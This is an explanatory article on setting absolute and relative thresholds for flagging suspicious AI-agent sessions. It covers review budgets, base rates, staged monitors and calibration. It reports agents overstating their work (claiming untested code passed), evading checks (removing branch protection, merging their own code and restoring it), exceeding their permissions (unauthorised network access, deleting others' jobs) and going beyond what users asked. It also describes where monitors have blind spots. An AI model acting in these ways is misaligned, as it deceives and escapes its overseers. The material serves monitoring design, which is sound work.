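# Relative versus absolute thresholds for flagging suspicious behaviour by AI agents

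## Two ways to decide which actions are suspicious

Absolute and relative thresholds are two rules for choosing which of an AI agent's actions deserve a closer look. Both start from a suspicion score, a number that an automatic monitor gives to each action or whole working session, with higher numbers for more suspicious cases. An absolute threshold selects every case that reaches a standard fixed in advance, while a relative threshold selects the cases that stand out most from a comparison group, such as the top 0.5% of a week's scores. Agents can produce far more activity than people can read, so the threshold in effect determines which small part of it a person sees.

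The distinction is older than AI agents. In 1963 the educational psychologist Robert Glaser separated tests that "depend upon an absolute standard of quality" from tests that "depend upon a relative standard". Fulcher and Svalberg (2013), in *Limited aspects of reality*, treat this passage as the start of a long argument among testers. An absolute standard is suited to deciding whether a trainee can safely operate a machine, and a relative one to choosing which ten of two hundred applicants to hire. Fraud investigators have used both for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) describes using statistics to produce a "suspicion score" that investigators use to decide where to look, since a score alone can seldom prove fraud.

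### What a monitor does

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that calls it repeatedly. At every step the model receives the whole conversation up to that point and produces either text or a tool call, such as a shell command or an email. The tool's result is added to the conversation for the next step. A monitor is a second system, often another language model, that checks the record of this conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by which part of the record it sees, when it gives a score, and how it computes the score. Their monitors score suspicion from 1 to 10, averaged over several samples, and raise a flag at the first message whose score reaches the threshold. A session's score under this rule is therefore the highest score of any message in it.

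Flagging a case means sending it for further review or blocking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that blocks actions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The monitor doesn't check harmless actions such as reading files. For riskier ones, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow the action. A quick yes-or-no filter runs first, and the classifier reasons at length about the action only if the filter flags it. The agent receives the reason for a block and may try another way.

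### Counting right and wrong flags

The running example is a made-up company whose agents carry out 100,000 sessions a week. Of these, 20 are bad, meaning that the agent did something its overseers would want to stop. The monitor gives each session one score. Scores of honest sessions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores of bad sessions follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The two curves overlap, so no cut-off separates all the bad sessions from all the honest ones. The company's reviewers can read 500 sessions a week, which is its audit budget.

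Suppose the company flags every session that scores at least 2.576. An average week then looks like this, in whole sessions:

| | Bad | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13 | 500 | 513 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 99,480 | 99,487 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The table gives four rates. The false positive rate is the share of honest sessions that the company flags, 500 out of 99,980, or 0.5%. The detection rate is the share of bad sessions that it flags, about 66% (13.3 out of 20 before rounding). Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad, here 2.6%. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are bad, 0.02%. The detection rate is also called "recall" or "power", and some papers report its complement, the false negative rate.

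A precision of 2.6% mostly reflects the low base rate of bad sessions rather than a broken monitor. Bolton and Hand give the standard illustration, in which a detector correctly classifies 99% of legitimate records and 99% of fraudulent ones, and one record in 1,000 is fraudulent. Only about 9 of every 100 records it flags are fraudulent, because 1% of the legitimate records outnumber 99% of the fraudulent ones. In the running example, bad sessions are five times rarer than that, and reviewers read nearly 40 honest sessions for each bad one they find.

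The example's gap of three standard deviations is roughly in line with published results. It gives an AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn bad case scores higher than a randomly drawn honest one, of about 0.98. Pramod and colleagues report 0.95 for their proposed monitors on harmful requests that a user splits into innocent-looking pieces, and 0.99 on attacks hidden in a tool's output. This is only a loose check, because an AUC summarises all possible cut-offs and reviewers can only use those that produce few false positives. If the company accepted a 10% false positive rate, the maximum in that benchmark, the example's monitor would catch 96% of bad sessions, but reviewers would face about 10,000 honest ones. At a 0.5% rate, the same monitor would catch 66% of bad sessions.

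Figures from working systems at such a strict setting are scarcer. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls from its own staff, and a detection rate of 83% on real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. The example's monitor would have a detection rate of about 64% at that false positive rate, so the example may understate detection a little. But the 83% comes from only 52 cases, and it measures detection of single actions, not sessions.

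### Absolute thresholds

An absolute threshold is the rule "flag if s ≥ t", where s is the case's score and t is a number chosen beforehand. The result doesn't depend on what other agents did that week. For example, since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks have had to report currency transactions of more than $10,000, however many there are. According to Bolton and Hand, there were over 10 million such reports in 1994, and the volume itself became a problem. People with money to hide also learned to split it into deposits just below the threshold.

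The standard can be a written rule instead of a number. Anthropic's classifier has more than twenty default rules on what to block, including disabling logs and sending internal data outside the company. The standard can also be a count. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and turns to the human user.

### Relative thresholds

To set t for a relative threshold, someone must first look at a comparison group. The group can be the rest of the batch, a set of similar agents, or the agent's own history.

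The simplest relative threshold is a ranking within a batch. The overseer sorts the week's sessions by score and flags the top k, where k is usually the number that reviewers can read. Tax authorities pick returns to examine this way. The US IRS scores returns by how much extra tax an examination is likely to bring in, and describes the score as a ranking device that lets it select only the highest-scored returns.

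Actions can't be ranked until the batch is complete, which is a problem for anyone who wants to block actions as well as review them. In one test session from Pramod and colleagues, an agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A ranking made at the end of the week would come too late to prevent the harm. A monitor that blocks in real time needs a cut-off set in advance, either a fixed value or one taken from the previous week's ranking.

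With a relative threshold, the overseer instead computes the mean m and standard deviation d of the scores in a group of similar agents, and flags a case if its score s is at least c standard deviations above the mean, that is, if (s − m) / d ≥ c. To detect credit card fraud, for example, Weston, Hand and colleagues (2017), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, find for each account a set of accounts that have behaved alike, and flag the account if it later moves strongly away from them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) summarises an early version, which formed the groups from thirteen weeks of spending and then watched the next four. If everybody spends more in December, an account that does the same stays close to its peers and isn't flagged.

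The same formula can measure an agent's distance from its own past behaviour, with m and d taken from that agent's earlier sessions. Anti-doping authorities in sport have moved to a similar comparison. They once compared athletes' blood with universal limits, such as a haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) of 50% for men. But Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić (2024), in *Athlete biological passport*, explain that about 10% of elite male rowers naturally exceed 51%, and that dopers could adjust their doses to stay under the limit, much as depositors did with the $10,000 rule. The Athlete Biological Passport, introduced in 2009, instead compares athletes with "their own natural baseline values", as ITA's guide for athletes, *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026), puts it. It calculates an expected range for each athlete from earlier tests and population data,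 and marks values that fall outside it.

Microsoft's identity-protection service already uses both relative and absolute thresholds for AI agents. It builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and marks the agent as risky if it signs in far more often than usual or tries to access resources it does not usually use. It also marks an agent as risky if it tries and fails to open something it is not authorised to access. This last rule is absolute because it does not depend on the agent's usual behaviour.

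A relative threshold becomes an absolute one if nobody updates it, even though it was originally set by comparison. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of an agent's activity as a baseline and then updating it on a rolling basis. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal.

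### Why the two rules agree in a stable population

Suppose the company's overseer flags the 500 highest-scoring sessions each week instead of every session that scores above 2.576. This barely changes the results. In a typical week the 500th-highest score is about 2.585, so the new rule skips about 13 sessions that the old one would have flagged. Nearly all of those are honest, and the new rule still catches 66% of the bad sessions.

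The reason is general. Let F(x) be the share of all sessions, honest and bad together, that score below x. The share that scores at least t is then 1 − F(t). Flagging the top share q means flagging everything from the score at which 1 − F(t) = q, and statisticians call that score the (1 − q) quantile of the population. For the company, q is 500 out of 100,000, or 0.005, and t has to satisfy

99,980 × P(honest score ≥ t) + 20 × P(bad score ≥ t) = 500,

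which gives t ≈ 2.585. As long as F stays the same from week to week, "the top 0.5%" and "at least 2.585" describe one rule in two ways.

The remaining variation from week to week is due to chance. If the cut-off is fixed at 2.585, the number of flagged sessions falls between roughly 455 and 545 in 95% of weeks. If the number of flags is fixed at 500, the cut-off varies from about 2.55 to 2.62. Both rules take sessions from the top of the same sorted list, so in any given week the rule that flags more sessions includes all those flagged by the other, and the two can disagree only about borderline cases.

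People switch easily between the two descriptions. IRS (2006), an older manual for American tax examiners, notes that many of the returns examined each year are above a "cutoff score", and then that the returns with the highest scores go to manual screening.

The same logic applies to distance rules, except that one rule can match several absolute thresholds. If all the company's agents are alike, flagging whatever lies 2.576 standard deviations above the average is the same as flagging scores above about 2.58. But suppose some agents do database maintenance and score one point higher on average, only because their ordinary commands look dangerous. A peer-group rule then sets the cut-off at about 3.58 for them and about 2.58 for everyone else. A single cut-off of 2.576 for all would flag nearly 6% of honest maintenance sessions, against 0.5% of other honest sessions. A peer-group rule is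 therefore equivalent to a list of absolute thresholds, one for each group, and a rule based on each agent's own past is equivalent to a longer list, one for each agent. In a stable population, someone could write that list once and never need to change it.

All of this assumes that the distribution of cases is stable. Guarantees for fixed cut-offs depend on the same assumption. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose a cut-off that keeps false alarms below a target rate, provided that the labelled past cases used to choose it come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor is used on. The two rules give different results under three conditions.

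Scores can shift, for instance because the agents get a new kind of work. A fixed cut-off then flags more or fewer sessions, while a rule that flags the top 500 still flags 500. Medical exams have had a similar problem with relative thresholds. When the same proportion of candidates passes at every sitting, the pass rate doesn't show whether candidates have got better or worse. According to *Changes in standard of candidates taking the MRCP(UK) Part 1 examination*, standards at the American Board of Internal Medicine fell between 1983 and 1988 as a result. The Board switched to pass marks based on the content of the questions.

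The two methods also give different results when the number of bad sessions jumps. A fixed cut-off flags correspondingly more sessions, while a top-500 list still flags only 500.

Comparing an agent with its peers relies on most of them behaving normally and independently of one another. Copies of the same model may all make the same bad choice, whether or not they communicate. This shifts the average towards that choice, so a relative threshold may not flag it.

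## How much review is affordable, and what it buys

Both kinds of threshold are limited by how many cases people can read, which in the running example is 500 sessions a week. At 15 minutes per session, that takes 125 hours, or three to four full-time reviewers. At $80 an hour, each review costs $20 and the week costs $10,000. These prices are imaginary, like the rest of the example. For that money the company finds about 13 bad sessions, at roughly $760 each.

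To decide whether to hire another reviewer, the company needs to know what the next review would find, which can be very different from what the average review finds. Both depend on how rare bad sessions are.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Bayes' rule shows what it would take to raise the example's precision of 2.6%. It is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the number of bad sessions for each honest one:

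odds that a flagged session is bad = odds that any session is bad × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Before anyone looks at the scores, the odds are about 1 to 5,000. At the cut-off of 2.576, a flag multiplies them by about 133 (66.4% / 0.5%), which brings them to about 1 to 38.

In 1999 Stefan Axelsson applied the same rule to intrusion detection, the automatic search for attackers in computer logs. Traces of attacks are so rare among harmless records that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does. In the running example, catching all 20 bad sessions at the same false positive rate would raise precision only from 2.6% to 3.8%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level, with the detection rate unchanged, would raise precision to about 21%.

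For half of the flagged sessions to be bad, the detection rate would have to be 5,000 times the false positive rate. The example's monitor reaches that ratio at a cut-off of about 4, where it flags around three bad sessions and three honest ones a week and misses the other 17 bad ones. Low precision alone is therefore a poor reason to raise a threshold. Reading 38 honest sessions to find one bad one costs the company $760, and whether that is too much depends on the damage a bad session does.

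### The base rate depends on what counts as bad

The example's base rate of 0.02% is an assumption. Real figures can be a hundred times higher or many thousands of times lower, and much of the difference comes from the definition of "bad".

Researchers had a language model judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents against written definitions. Severe "overselling" and severe "monitor evasion" each appeared in just under 2% of sessions. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Overselling means leaving the user with a better impression of the work than the record supports, for instance by reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's own work without permission. In one case, an agent removed the review requirement that protected a project's main branch, merged its own code, then restored the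 requirement.

Small choices in these definitions could change the rate a lot. For example, an agent that skipped a check counted as evading the monitor even if it openly told the user. Many sessions had no review step, so they could not contain monitor evasion. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from a single user, possibly because that user had given agents explicit rules about code review. The rate might be well above 2% at a company with similar rules and almost zero at one without any.

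The base rate also depends on whether one counts sessions or single actions. *SWE-chat*, a public dataset that supplied many of these sessions, contains 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 calls per session. If each severe session contained just one bad call, a rate of 1.9% per session would be about 0.03% per call. Someone setting a threshold for single actions would then face a base rate about sixty times lower than someone setting one for whole sessions, for the same agent behaviour.

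Serious incidents are at the other extreme. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases like those in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe. That is one incident per 120 million transcripts searched, and only one per 2.3 million even among those the first scan picked out.

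Suppose the example company adopted a broad definition, with a base rate of 2%. It would have 2,000 bad sessions a week instead of 20. If the monitor separated them from honest sessions as well as before, the cut-off of 2.576 would flag about 1,820 sessions, 73% of them bad. But reviewers can read only 500. If they read the 500 with the highest scores, about 490 would be bad, so they would waste little time but still miss about three quarters of the bad sessions. The assumption about the monitor is also optimistic, because omissions, such as failing to mention that a required review never took place, are hard to spot. The judge has to check the entire transcript to find them.

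### Two readings of the same budget

AI control is research on ways to use AI models safely even if they are working against their overseers. Studies in this field usually allow people to review a small share of episodes, typically 1–5% according to *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents* (Chally and Jenish, 2026). They often measure that share as a false positive rate on honest work, so "a budget of 0.5%" can mean either that people review 0.5% of all sessions or that the monitor flags 0.5% of the honest ones.

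In the running example the two are nearly the same. The first reading gives 500 reviews a week, and the second gives 513, because the 13 flagged bad sessions come on top of the 500 honest ones. In general, with N sessions, a base rate π, a detection rate D and a false positive rate F, the number of flags is

N × [(1 − π) × F + π × D].

The second term adds little when bad sessions are rare, but it accounts for most of the flags when they are common. At a base rate of 2%, a threshold with a 0.5% false positive rate already produces 1,820 flags, more than three times 0.5% of all sessions. If half of all sessions were bad, the same threshold would flag about 33,500, a third of the total.

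An experimenter may have good reason to use a test set in which half the cases are bad, since a detection rate measured on only a few bad cases is unreliable. But under the first reading, results from such a set would be useless, because reviewing 500 of 100,000 cases can catch at most 1% of the 50,000 bad ones, even with a perfect monitor. A false positive rate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many bad cases the experimenter included. Somebody planning a review team still needs the first reading, so they have to convert the published figure using the formula above and an estimate of the base rate.

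### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a session is bad, L the loss that a review prevents if it is, and c the cost of the review. Reading the session is worthwhile if

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L.

L is the loss prevented, which can be much smaller than the loss caused. If an agent has already deleted a database by the time someone reads the session, the review can only prevent further losses, such as a second deletion.

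The chance p isn't the same as precision, which is an average over all flagged sessions. In the running example the highest-scored sessions are very likely to be bad, while those near the cut-off almost never are. At a score s, the bell curve for bad sessions is exp(3s − 4.5) times as high as the one for honest sessions. Multiplying that ratio by the base odds of 1 to 5,000 gives the odds that a session with exactly this score is bad. The table applies the calculation to budgets of different sizes:

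| Sessions read per week | Bad sessions among them | Precision | Chance that the last session read is bad | Loss needed to justify the last review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 9.1% | 2.5% | 40 × cost |
| 500 | 13.2 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 190 × cost |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 1.5% | 0.24% | 410 × cost |
| 2,000 | 16.5 | 0.8% | 0.11% | 940 × cost |
| 5,000 | 18.2 | 0.4% | 0.03% | 3,200 × cost |

Reviewers find nine bad sessions in the first 100 reviews and four more in the next 400. At the company's cut-off, a session has about a 0.5% chance of being bad, so a review is worth its cost only if catching a bad session prevents a loss of more than roughly 200 times that cost, or about $4,000 at $20 per review. Someone who instead used the average precision across all 500 reviews, 2.6%, would conclude that a loss of under $800 was enough and pay for far too many reviews.

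Suppose catching a bad session prevents $10,000 of damage on average. Every session with more than a 0.2% chance of being bad is then worth reading. There are about 1,180 of those a week, and the company's reviewers can read fewer than half of them.

### When there are more worthwhile reviews than reviewers

If the company can do at most k reviews, it has to choose among the worthwhile ones. Let x be 1 for a session it reads and 0 otherwise. The company wants to maximise the sum of x × (p × L − c) over all sessions, with at most k of the x's equal to 1.

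The standard way to solve a problem like this is to put an extra price λ on each review, as if the company had to rent the reviewer's time slot as well as pay for it. It then reads a session only if

p × L > c + λ,

and raises λ from zero until only k sessions qualify. Economists call λ the shadow price of the limit. It equals the amount that the company would gain from one more slot. In the example, the session at the cut-off has an expected loss of about $52 (0.5% of $10,000, before rounding), and the review costs $20, so λ is about $32. The company should be willing to pay a reviewer overtime for an extra session as long as the total cost stays below $52.

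A rule that flags the top 500 sessions each week is a cost rule in which the price of a review, c + λ, adjusts weekly so that exactly 500 sessions qualify. With an absolute threshold, the price stays fixed and the number of reviews varies, provided p and L don't change for a given score.

The shadow price can change a lot. If the number of bad sessions jumped from 20 to 200 in a week, the session at the bottom of the top-500 list would have a 6% chance of being bad, and one more slot would be worth over $600. The company would learn of the jump only when its reviewers found about 126 bad sessions instead of 13, and it should then find more reviewers quickly. In a week with only two bad sessions, the last session on the list would have an expected loss of $5, so a $20 review would waste money. A true shadow price never falls below zero, because the company could leave the slot empty. Always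 filling the list removes that option, so it helps to treat k as a maximum.

The relative rule has a large practical advantage here. To use the cost rule directly, the overseer has to turn scores into probabilities, which requires an estimate of the base rate. If that estimate is ten times too high, so is nearly every p in the relevant range. Picking the top 500 requires no estimate. It gives the same list as the cost rule with a shadow price, provided that a higher score always means a higher p and that all sessions have the same L and reading time.

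The last condition often fails. An agent with access to a production database can do more damage than one that formats slides. Reviewers should read a session with a 0.3% chance of causing a $50,000 loss before one with a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, so the list should be in order of p × L. If some sessions also take much longer to read than others, the company should rank sessions by expected gain per hour of reading.

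A monitor in use at Anthropic makes some allowance for this. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude assesses each of its conversations for harmful requests right after responding, and gives a verdict and a priority score for human review. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If the priorities are about right, the 78% understates how much of the potential harm the monitor catches. However, both figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out harmful conversations that both systems miss.

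### Using cheap reviews to save expensive ones

At a false positive rate of 1%, the example company would wrongly flag about 1,000 sessions a week, twice as many as its reviewers can read. One solution is to add a second automatic stage that checks flagged sessions more carefully before any person reads them.

Suppose this second stage passes on 90% of the bad sessions it receives and 5% of the honest ones. The company can then set a much lower first cut-off. If the first stage flags 5,000 sessions, these include 18 of the 20 bad ones. The second stage passes on about 16 bad sessions and 249 honest ones, so people read about 265 sessions instead of 500 and see 16 bad ones instead of 13. A model has to read the 5,000 flagged sessions first, so the cost rule applies again, with a much smaller c.

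The gain depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If the first model wrongly flags honest database maintenance, the second may well flag it too, and then far more than 5% of the honest sessions will still be flagged after the second stage. The two models can also miss the same bad sessions. Calculations like this one assume independent errors, so their results are best cases.

Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of AI agents in stages like these. The company describes the system in an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on that document, lists how much of each kind of traffic the automatic monitors score:

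| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share scored |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

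About half of the text from agent software at some point reaches the fuller monitor, which reads prompts as well as outputs. A second stage then removes false positives and leaves researchers about 50 trajectories a week to read, each a record of an agent's work from start to finish. That is a tenth of the example company's budget.

The sampling rates look like a rough version of the cost rule. Review by a model also costs money, and Anthropic samples tool calls that could do serious damage at a higher rate than ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the lowest rates in the table may be out of date.

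### Sessions that nobody scores

Either kind of threshold works only on cases that have a score. If the monitor scores a random quarter of the example company's sessions, that quarter contains on average five of the 20 bad ones. Reviewers can then read the top 500 of 25,000 sessions, a larger share than before, and they find about four of the five. But the detection rate across all 20 falls from 66% to 21%, and lowering the cut-off can't raise it above 25%.

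At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor scores 200 sessions a week. Even if reviewers read all of them, with no threshold, they would find a bad session only about once every 25 weeks. At a rate of 0.02%, finding one would take nearly five years.

Sampling individual actions is less likely to miss misbehaviour that takes many actions. If a monitor samples actions at rate s and a session contains m bad ones, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)^m. With five bad actions, that chance is 76% at a 25% sampling rate and 1% at a 0.2% rate. If the misbehaviour is a single destructive command, the chance is only s. Even when a suspicious action is sampled, seeing it out of context may not be enough to recognise it.

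Some traffic may have no chance of being sampled. The commentary on Anthropic's report describes an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. People found out because they noticed the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a monitoring record.

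The search for unauthorised access had a similar gap. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic later discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and one of the four incidents was in that set. A stricter or looser definition of a suspicious transcript would not have caught that incident, because the scan did not include those transcripts.

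For this reason monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators test separately whether monitors cover every setting in which a developer uses its models internally and whether those monitors would detect a rogue agent. A published detection rate is normally evidence only for the second claim. To estimate the share of all bad sessions that reach a person, multiply the detection rate by the coverage, which is likely to be lowest in settings nobody has thought to monitor.

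### What reviewers miss

Reviewers miss some of the bad sessions they see, although so far each one has counted as found. In one experiment, 1,053 testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and they caught fewer as they saw more prompts.

If the example company's reviewers did equally badly, they would recognise fewer than two of the 13 bad sessions they read each week. A review would then be worthwhile only if p × r × L > c, where r is the chance that a reviewer recognises a bad session. At r = 13.6%, the loss needed to justify the last of the 500 reviews rises from roughly 200 times its cost to about 1,400 times. This is probably too pessimistic for the company, since judging a stream of single commands is a different task from spending 15 minutes on a session that a monitor has already flagged. But with a low-precision monitor, reviewers also see long runs of harmless cases and may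 come to expect the next one to be harmless.

Anthropic has had trouble with this step in its own training process, where automatic monitors flag faulty training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) and people decide what to do about them. It reports that by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them, and that it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. Reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

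If reviewers get worse as their workload grows, they can find fewer bad sessions with a larger budget. Doubling the example's budget from 500 to 1,000 sessions raises the number of bad sessions on the list from 13.2 to 15.0. If the same people do the extra reading and their catch rate falls by more than 12%, say from 80% to below 70%, the company finds fewer bad sessions and pays twice as much. It would do better to keep the list at 500 and give each session more time, or to hire more people so that nobody reads more than before. It can measure the catch rate by slipping known bad sessions into the list.

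## Setting an absolute threshold

A review budget limits how many sessions people read but doesn't determine which ones. With an absolute threshold, someone decides this in advance, either by writing down what agents may not do or by setting a cut-off on the suspicion score. A written standard depends on its author's foresight and the judgement of whoever applies it, while a numerical cut-off depends on a good sample of past sessions.

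### A written standard for each action

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of a written standard in practice. Outside auto mode, the program asks for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic reports that people gradually stop paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a classifier grants or refuses approval instead of the user.

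Many actions never reach the classifier. For example, agents can edit files inside the user's project without a check because the user can review the changes later. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and attempts to start other agents. Users can add rules that always allow certain commands, but auto mode suspends the broadest of these, such as permission to run any shell command, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier.

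The classifier checks each case in a fixed order. It starts with the block rules, which forbid actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, running code from unfamiliar projects and interfering with jobs that the agent did not start. It then checks for exceptions, which are harmless actions that technically match a rule, such as installing a package that the project already lists as required. Finally, it checks whether the user authorised the action. Throughout, it has to assess what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If an agent writes a destructive command into a file and then runs the file, the classifier assesses the command in the file.

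Authorisation is the hardest part to write down. Under the rule, anything an agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and it started deleting branches on the shared server. The classifier would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another incident, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

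The same command can pass in one session and fail in another, because the result depends on what the user asked for. The standard is still absolute because it doesn't depend on what other agents do. Anthropic also tried a classifier that was given only the agent's tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

When one agent starts another, the second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does looks authorised. The task is therefore checked when the first agent hands it over, while the classifier can still detect whether the user requested it.

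### Two stages, and how well they work

The classifier's quick first stage has instructions to err on the side of blocking, and its slower second stage has instructions to reason carefully. There is no number to adjust here, so the wording of the instructions acts as the threshold. Anthropic measured the errors on real tool calls, on real "overeager" actions (an agent trying to help but going beyond what the user authorised), and on invented attempts to leak data:

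| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 invented leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would wrongly block about 850 of the 10,000 real calls. The second stage clears about 810 of those, but it also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. These rates are close to those assumed for the example company's second stage, which kept 90% of bad sessions and 5% of honest ones. By Bayes' rule, a flag from the first stage multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by about 11, and a block by both stages multiplies them by about 200.

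The full system's 0.4% false-positive rate is more reliable than its 17% miss rate. The 0.4% comes from 40 wrong blocks and has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% comes from nine misses in 52, with an interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate is even less reliable, because Anthropic tuned that stage on the same 52 actions. It also doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. An independent stress test on different tasks found many more misses.

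In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, for instance that a command would overwrite a project's shared history, but then accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. The user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), or had approved a similar action before. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. A stricter standard for consent would presumably also block more actions that users want.

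According to Anthropic, whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but it may be a step backwards for someone who actually reads every request. The company advises against using it to replace careful human review of critical systems.

A low false positive rate per call can still add up over a whole session. If a session contains 59 tool calls, the average in the *SWE-chat* data, and errors are independent, a 0.4% rate per call gives about a 21% chance of at least one wrong block. This would be intolerable if a block ended the session. In auto mode the agent can try again, so a false positive usually causes only a short detour. A monitor that calls in a person each time would need a much lower false positive rate.

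### Standards with several levels

An overseer can also write several standards and attach a different response to each. OpenAI does this for the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026 the company described a monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, that read the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning, and rated its severity. People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. Over five months the system covered tens of millions of trajectories. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level outside tests.

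That is about 46 moderate alerts a week, or at most one for every 20,000 trajectories. A monitor with the example company's 0.5% false positive rate would have raised at least 100,000 alerts on the same traffic. Either OpenAI's monitor had very few false positives, or its standard was strict enough to miss many real cases, or both. We can't tell which from the number of alerts. For the same reason, the absence of alerts at the highest level doesn't show that nothing that serious happened, only that the monitor flagged nothing that serious. OpenAI did report that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported independently, but employees report what they happen to notice, and those cases are probably easier to detect than average.

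The company has since rebuilt the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automatic layers before any human response: probes that read the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the record, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The number of alerts that reach a person now depends on several thresholds, so alert counts would not be comparable with those from the old system.

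### A cut-off on a score

A numerical threshold needs less foresight and more data. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect recent sessions from ordinary use and confirm that they are honest. These form the calibration set.
2. Give each session one score. If the monitor scores every action, use the highest score in the session.
3. Choose a tolerable false positive rate. The example company can read 500 sessions a week out of 100,000, so it chooses 0.5%.
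4. Sort the scores and find the value that only 0.5% of them exceed. With 10,000 sessions, this is roughly the 50th-highest score.
5. Raise the cut-off by a margin, because the calibration set is only a sample.

The first step is the most expensive. If confirming that a session is honest takes as long as any other review, 10,000 of them would cost the company $200,000, or twenty weeks of its review budget. The company could instead skip the confirmation and use a random sample of past sessions. At a base rate of 0.02%, a sample of that size would contain about two bad sessions, which would hardly move the cut-off.

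A base rate of 2% makes the cut-off far too high. The sample then contains about 200 bad sessions, which fill nearly all of the top 50 places. This puts the cut-off near 3.7 instead of 2.576, and the monitor misses about three quarters of the bad sessions. The warning sign would be that nearly every flagged session turns out to be bad, which reviewers might mistake for excellent precision.

### How large a margin

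The margin in the fifth step doesn't have to be a guess. Schirmer and colleagues use conformal risk control, a method that corrects the measured false positive rate for the size of the calibration set. Let n be the number of honest calibration cases, R(t) the share of them that score at least t, and ε the tolerated rate. The method picks the lowest cut-off t that satisfies

n / (n + 1) × R(t) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

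(Their scores measure safety, so they flag low scores and pick the highest cut-off. The formula is otherwise the same.) If k calibration cases reach the cut-off, the left side is (k + 1) / (n + 1), so the method counts the next, unseen case as if it were a false alarm. With 10,000 cases and a target of 0.5%, k can be at most 49 instead of 50, so the correction is tiny. With few cases it matters a lot. Even when k is zero, 1 / (n + 1) must not exceed 0.005, so the company needs at least 199 honest sessions. With fewer, no cut-off satisfies the formula, and the only way to guarantee the target is never to flag anything.

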